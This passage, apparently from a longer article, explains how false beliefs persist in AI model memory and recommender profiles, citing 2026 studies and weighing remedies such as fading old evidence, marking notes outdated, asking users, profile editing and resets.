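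In *When Errors Become Memories*, Xiao, Wang and colleagues (2026) traced a single error through simulated conversations with an assistant. They built 144 dialogues of 15 turns each, with a language model playing the user. At turn 3, they replaced the assistant's reply with either a correct version or a nearly identical one containing a false statement, for example about the user's preferences, plans or routines.

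The false statement could then spread if the assistant wrote it into memory or if the user's next question built on it. The researchers controlled these two routes separately, so they could run each dialogue with the error in memory, in the next question, in both or in neither. They kept only the dialogues in which the false statement entered memory, 125 for Qwen2.5-7B and 120 for OLMo3-7B. The results therefore measure how long stored errors last, but not how often assistants store them.

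One turn after the error, Qwen's ordinary answers contained it 58 percentage points more often than in the clean dialogues, and OLMo's contained it 64 points more often. By the twelfth turn, these differences had fallen to 4 and 7 points. The error lasted longer in memory and in answers to direct questions about the false statement. An assistant can therefore seem to have recovered only because the conversation has moved on to other subjects.

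In both models, errors persisted longer through memory than through changes in the user's questions. In Qwen, errors about preferences lasted longest, mainly because they stayed in memory. In OLMo, errors about plans lasted longest, and the user's changed questions helped to sustain them.

Xiao and colleagues then tried repairing Qwen's dialogues once, before turn 6. They measured how much more often the model gave the wrong answer to direct questions after the repair than in the clean dialogues.

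| What they restored | Remaining effect | Reduction |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.178 | |
| The conversation, including the previous reply ("question repair") | 0.129 | 27.5% |
| The memory | 0.053 | 70.2% |
| Both | 0.003 | 98.3% |

If a user deletes a false note but continues the conversation that produced it, some of the effect will probably remain because the earlier messages are still in context. Starting a new chat after the deletion would remove both influences.

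A real repair would be harder, because a developer has no clean copy to restore and must first work out what the note should have said. Both models are also small, the dialogues are simulated, and each memory update could be at most 256 tokens long. Some errors may have faded only because newer material crowded them out, which would happen more slowly in a larger memory. When a different model, GLM-5.2, judged all the results again, it found fewer errors, but memory was still the stronger route.

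### Correcting the error

Each remedy gives up some useful knowledge along with the mistake.

| Remedy | What it can lose |
|---|---|
| Giving old evidence less weight | Lasting tastes and facts that rarely come up, such as an allergy |
| Marking an entry as superseded | A note that was still valid, if the system judges wrongly |
| Asking the user | Good behavioural evidence, if a careless answer overrides it |
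| Letting the user edit the profile | Patterns that are real but that she doesn't recognize in herself |
| Full reset | Everything the system had right |

#### Giving old evidence less weight

Suppose the shop multiplies the weight of all earlier reactions by 0.99 each time it shows another book. After 69 more books, a reaction counts half as much as a new one. This doesn't help a shop that relies on raw click rates, because zero clicks on one crime novel is a rate of zero whatever its weight.

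Letting old evidence fade does help if the shop also has a prior that doesn't fade. With a Beta(1,1) prior and one ignored crime novel, the estimated click rate is 1/(2 + w), where w is the remaining weight of that miss. The estimate starts at 1/3 and rises towards 1/2 as the miss fades. It passes 40%, the true rate for dinosaur books, when w falls below 0.5, so even a greedy shop will usually try crime fiction again within about 70 books. Without the fading, it had a 44% chance of never doing so.

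Faster forgetting makes the estimates noisier. With a multiplier of 0.9, an old reaction loses half its weight in fewer than seven books, but the estimated click rate for each topic is typically off by 11 points. Crime fiction would look worse than dinosaur books about a tenth of the time, even if the shop kept showing plenty of both. With 0.99, the typical error is 3.5 points and such mix-ups almost disappear. Fast forgetting also strengthens the hot stove effect, since one recent disappointment can outweigh a long record of successes.

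Forgetting everything at the same rate suits a shop's recommender better than an assistant. An assistant can let last month's interest in jasmine tea fade, but it should remember a milk allergy even if the user mentioned it only once.

#### Marking an entry as superseded

An assistant that stores a correction alongside the old note can still act on the old note. In *When Retrieval Is Not Enough*, Poikarayil, Babu and colleagues (2026) gave two models four numbered statements and told them that higher numbers replaced lower ones. When the statements were the current fact and three unrelated ones, both models answered all 74 questions correctly. When the outdated fact replaced one of the unrelated statements, accuracy fell to 44.6% for Qwen2.5-7B and 87.8% for Qwen3-14B. All 50 errors repeated the outdated fact.

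The effect may be smaller for personal preferences. In this test, the outdated facts often matched common knowledge while the updates were invented, such as a claim that Thomas Kyd wrote *The Marriage of Figaro*. The models may have been answering from their training data, which has no information about whether a particular user likes camomile.

Still, the safest course is to withhold the outdated note from the model unless a question concerns the past. CUPMEM does roughly this. When new evidence arrives, it classifies each affected note as active, outdated or uncertain, and it bases answers on the active ones. In Chao and colleagues' test, CUPMEM raised GPT-4o-mini's overall accuracy from 8.7% to 68.0%. Most of the gain came from recognizing outdated notes and rejecting requests that relied on them. On ordinary requests, GPT-4o-mini with CUPMEM reached only 37.5%, well below Gemini 3.1 Pro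 with no memory system.

The system may also have drawn conclusions from the note it has just corrected. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *PACMI*, link each note to the notes that depend on it. If a user moves from Sydney to San Francisco, their system marks the Sydney address as superseded and the restaurant suggestions based on it as needing review. It keeps the original text, so it can still answer questions about where the user used to live. In the bookshop, the same links would connect the dinosaur purchase to a guess that the customer has young children.

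The benefit of following the links is uncertain. In a test of 300 questions, turning this step off raised the number of wrong answers from 3 to 11, a difference that could be due to chance. The researchers also supplied the links themselves, but a real assistant would have to record them when it wrote its notes.

#### Rewriting the summary or keeping the original records

Xiao and colleagues compared separate records of each exchange with a summary that the assistant rewrote after every turn. The error steadily faded from the summary but stayed in the records. This seems to favour rewriting, although a summary can lose correct information in the same way.

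Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Useful Memories Become Faulty When Continuously Updated by LLMs*, show that repeatedly updating a model's notes can make it worse at tasks it could already do. They chose 19 visual puzzles that GPT-5.4 could solve without any memory. The model then wrote lessons from the puzzles' correct solutions, updating its notes after each one. With those notes, it solved only about 54% of the same puzzles. When it wrote its notes from all the solutions in one pass, it solved every puzzle.

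In a separate test, they restricted what the model could do at each update.

| How the model updated its memory | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Rewrote existing notes | 43.2% |
| Only added notes, with earlier notes visible | 50.0% |
| Added and deleted notes, without editing any | 64.0% |
| Only added notes, with earlier notes hidden | 70.0% |
| Kept the original records and wrote no lessons | 76.6% |

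Hiding the earlier notes raised accuracy by 20 points, so an early mistake in the notes seems to distort later ones, which is path dependence within the memory. The tasks were puzzles, though, and user profiles may be less affected, because a fact like "allergic to milk" is easier to copy accurately than a lesson about solving puzzles.

Together, the two studies support keeping the original records, marking the faulty ones so that the assistant no longer uses them, and rebuilding the summary from the rest in one pass. The drawback is that the records keep growing, so the company holds more and more personal data.

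#### Asking the user

When a preference has become doubtful, most people want the assistant to check. In *Adaptive Personalization Under Preference Epistemic Uncertainty*, Dey, Das and colleagues (2026) showed annotators 500 dialogues in five languages and asked them to choose between replies that handled a preference differently. They also recorded how eight models responded in such situations.

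| State of the preference | People chose a reply that simply acted on it | Models mainly acted on it |
|---|---|---|
| Stated and never contradicted | 90.4% | 83% |
| Uncertain | 8.5% | 59% |
| Revised by newer evidence | 6.2% | 52% |

When a preference was uncertain, most annotators chose a reply that asked an open question, checked whether the old preference still held, or offered a range of options. Even after newer evidence had revised the preference, about two-thirds still chose one of these more cautious replies, and only 26.2% chose a reply that simply switched to the new preference. But the annotators were reading isolated dialogues, and people who face such questions every day may be less patient.

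The models could usually identify a good reply. Given four candidates, two of them acceptable, they picked an acceptable one 85% of the time. When the researchers told the models which approach to take, they followed the instruction on 95% of turns. But general instructions about when to use each approach mostly made them more cautious everywhere, even when the preference was settled. Developers may therefore do better to choose the approach before the model starts writing. For example, whenever a relevant note is marked uncertain, the software could add an instruction to ask the user.

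#### Letting the user edit the profile

A readable profile lets the user correct a mistake that the assistant hasn't noticed. Wojtowicz, Nayak and Andreas (2026), in *From Weights to Words*, tested this in two preregistered experiments, one with 450 people judging moral dilemmas and one with 449 people choosing films. Each person made 20 choices between two options. In the editing groups, a program displayed three inferences in plain language after each choice, such as how much the person liked emotional depth in a film. Some people could confirm or remove each inference, and others could change its level, from "skip" to "love".

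| Type of edit | Change in accuracy, dilemmas | Change in accuracy, films |
|---|---|---|
| Confirm or remove | +4.5 points | −0.7 points (could be chance) |
| Change the level | +2.3 points | +2.6 points |

In all four cases, people preferred the profile that included their edits to the one the same program learned from their choices alone. This was true even for films in the confirm-or-remove group, where the edits had not improved the predictions. User satisfaction is therefore poor evidence that an edited profile is more accurate.

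The edits helped most when the program had only a few choices to learn from, and less as it got more, so editing is especially promising during cold start. But the participants were correcting fresh inferences within a single session. Someone looking at a year-old profile may not remember what led to an entry.

#### Platform controls and full resets

Most large platforms don't show users a complete profile, but they do offer buttons for rejecting individual items. Kaplan and colleagues' TikTok audit was designed to test complaints that the "Not Interested" button didn't remember users' preferences, according to Northeastern Global News (2026). In the test described earlier, the button cut cooking videos by 84% while the accounts kept using it, compared with 48% for skipping them. But Kaplan and colleagues note that the app makes the button hard to find.

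Results on YouTube are older and less encouraging. Mozilla's 2022 study *Does This Button Work?* used data from 22,722 volunteers to compare users of four controls with a group whose clicks sent no feedback. Each control reduced unwanted recommendations only slightly. "Dislike" prevented 12% of them and "Not interested" 11%, according to Android Central's *Your YouTube dislikes don't really change anything, study finds*.

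A later audit, *How to Train Your YouTube Recommender to Avoid Unwanted Videos* (2023), found that "Not interested" was the most effective option, but nearly half of the people surveyed didn't know about it. No method significantly reduced unwanted suggestions beside the video being watched.

The 84% and 11% figures aren't directly comparable as measures of how well the buttons work, because they come from different kinds of accounts. The TikTok accounts were new, had one strong interest, and rejected it consistently. Mozilla's volunteers were real people with long histories, and an occasional click on a button may do little to offset years of viewing.

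TikTok also lets users refresh the whole feed. A reset like this removes the false evidence, but it sends the user back to cold start. Under the greedy policy described earlier, with one trial item per topic, the shop stops recommending crime fiction to about 26% of customers like this one. If it resets only those customers, about 26% of them get stuck again, so the overall share falls to about 7%. If it resets everybody, the share stays at 26%, because the reset traps as many well-served customers as it frees. The shop should therefore reset only profiles that show signs of error, and explore more afterwards.

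Tests by Gusak and colleagues suggest that recommendations may recover on average within about a dozen interactions. Rare facts take much longer to relearn. *Beyond Explicit and Implicit* (2025) describes a user who turned personalization off and later back on because the general feed was much less relevant. In the same study, 12 participants expressed dissatisfaction by leaving a platform or switching to another, and only 2 by refreshing the feed.

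A partial reset would keep more of what the system got right. The bookshop could discard the clicks that followed its own dinosaur recommendations but keep her searches, the books she found herself, and anything she told the shop directly.

### Checking that the error does not return

After a repair, the tester should ask the system directly about the corrected fact, because ordinary answers may not involve it. The tester should then repeat the question in a new conversation and again after the next memory update, which might bring the error back from an old chat.

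It also matters whether the old information has gone, not just whether the new information is there. Uddin, Shubham and colleagues (2026), in *From Recall to Forgetting*, measure both in simulated conversations that span up to three months. Their score for each answer is

max(0, P − λ(1 − A)),

where P is the share of current facts that the answer includes, A is the share of outdated facts that it leaves out, and λ is the proportion of all the facts checked that are outdated. If an answer should include three current facts and leave out one outdated one, but includes all four, it scores 1 − ¼ = 0.75.

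Across six memory systems, the average penalty for outdated facts rose from 18.2 points out of 300 with a week of conversations to 29.5 with three months. The researchers examined 25 bad recommendations from the best system and traced 16 to outdated preferences. One user had moved from non-fiction to contemporary fiction, but the system still suggested a historical biography. A developer checking a particular repair should report A separately, because an answer that repeats the corrected error can still score 0.75.

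A recommender needs a different check, because its feedback loop can rebuild the error. The shop can simulate the repaired profile alongside a copy that never included the dinosaur purchase, have the same simulated reader choose from both pages, and measure the gap D(n) again. If the gap grows after the repair, some of the old evidence is still affecting the shop's recommendations.

An error can also return through memories imported from another assistant. In March 2026, Google's *Make the switch* introduced a way to bring such memories into Gemini. The user copies a prompt into the old assistant, then pastes its reply into Gemini and adds it to memory. *A Durable Synthesis of You* (Gaertner, 2026) points out that such a log reflects a system's interpretation of what the user meant more than what she said. If the old assistant wrongly recorded that she likes jasmine tea, the error can be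 imported too, possibly without the conversation that would have exposed it. Deleting it from the old assistant later won't remove it from Gemini. The new assistant should therefore label imported notes as second-hand, keep any dates that come with them, and ask before relying on one for the first time.
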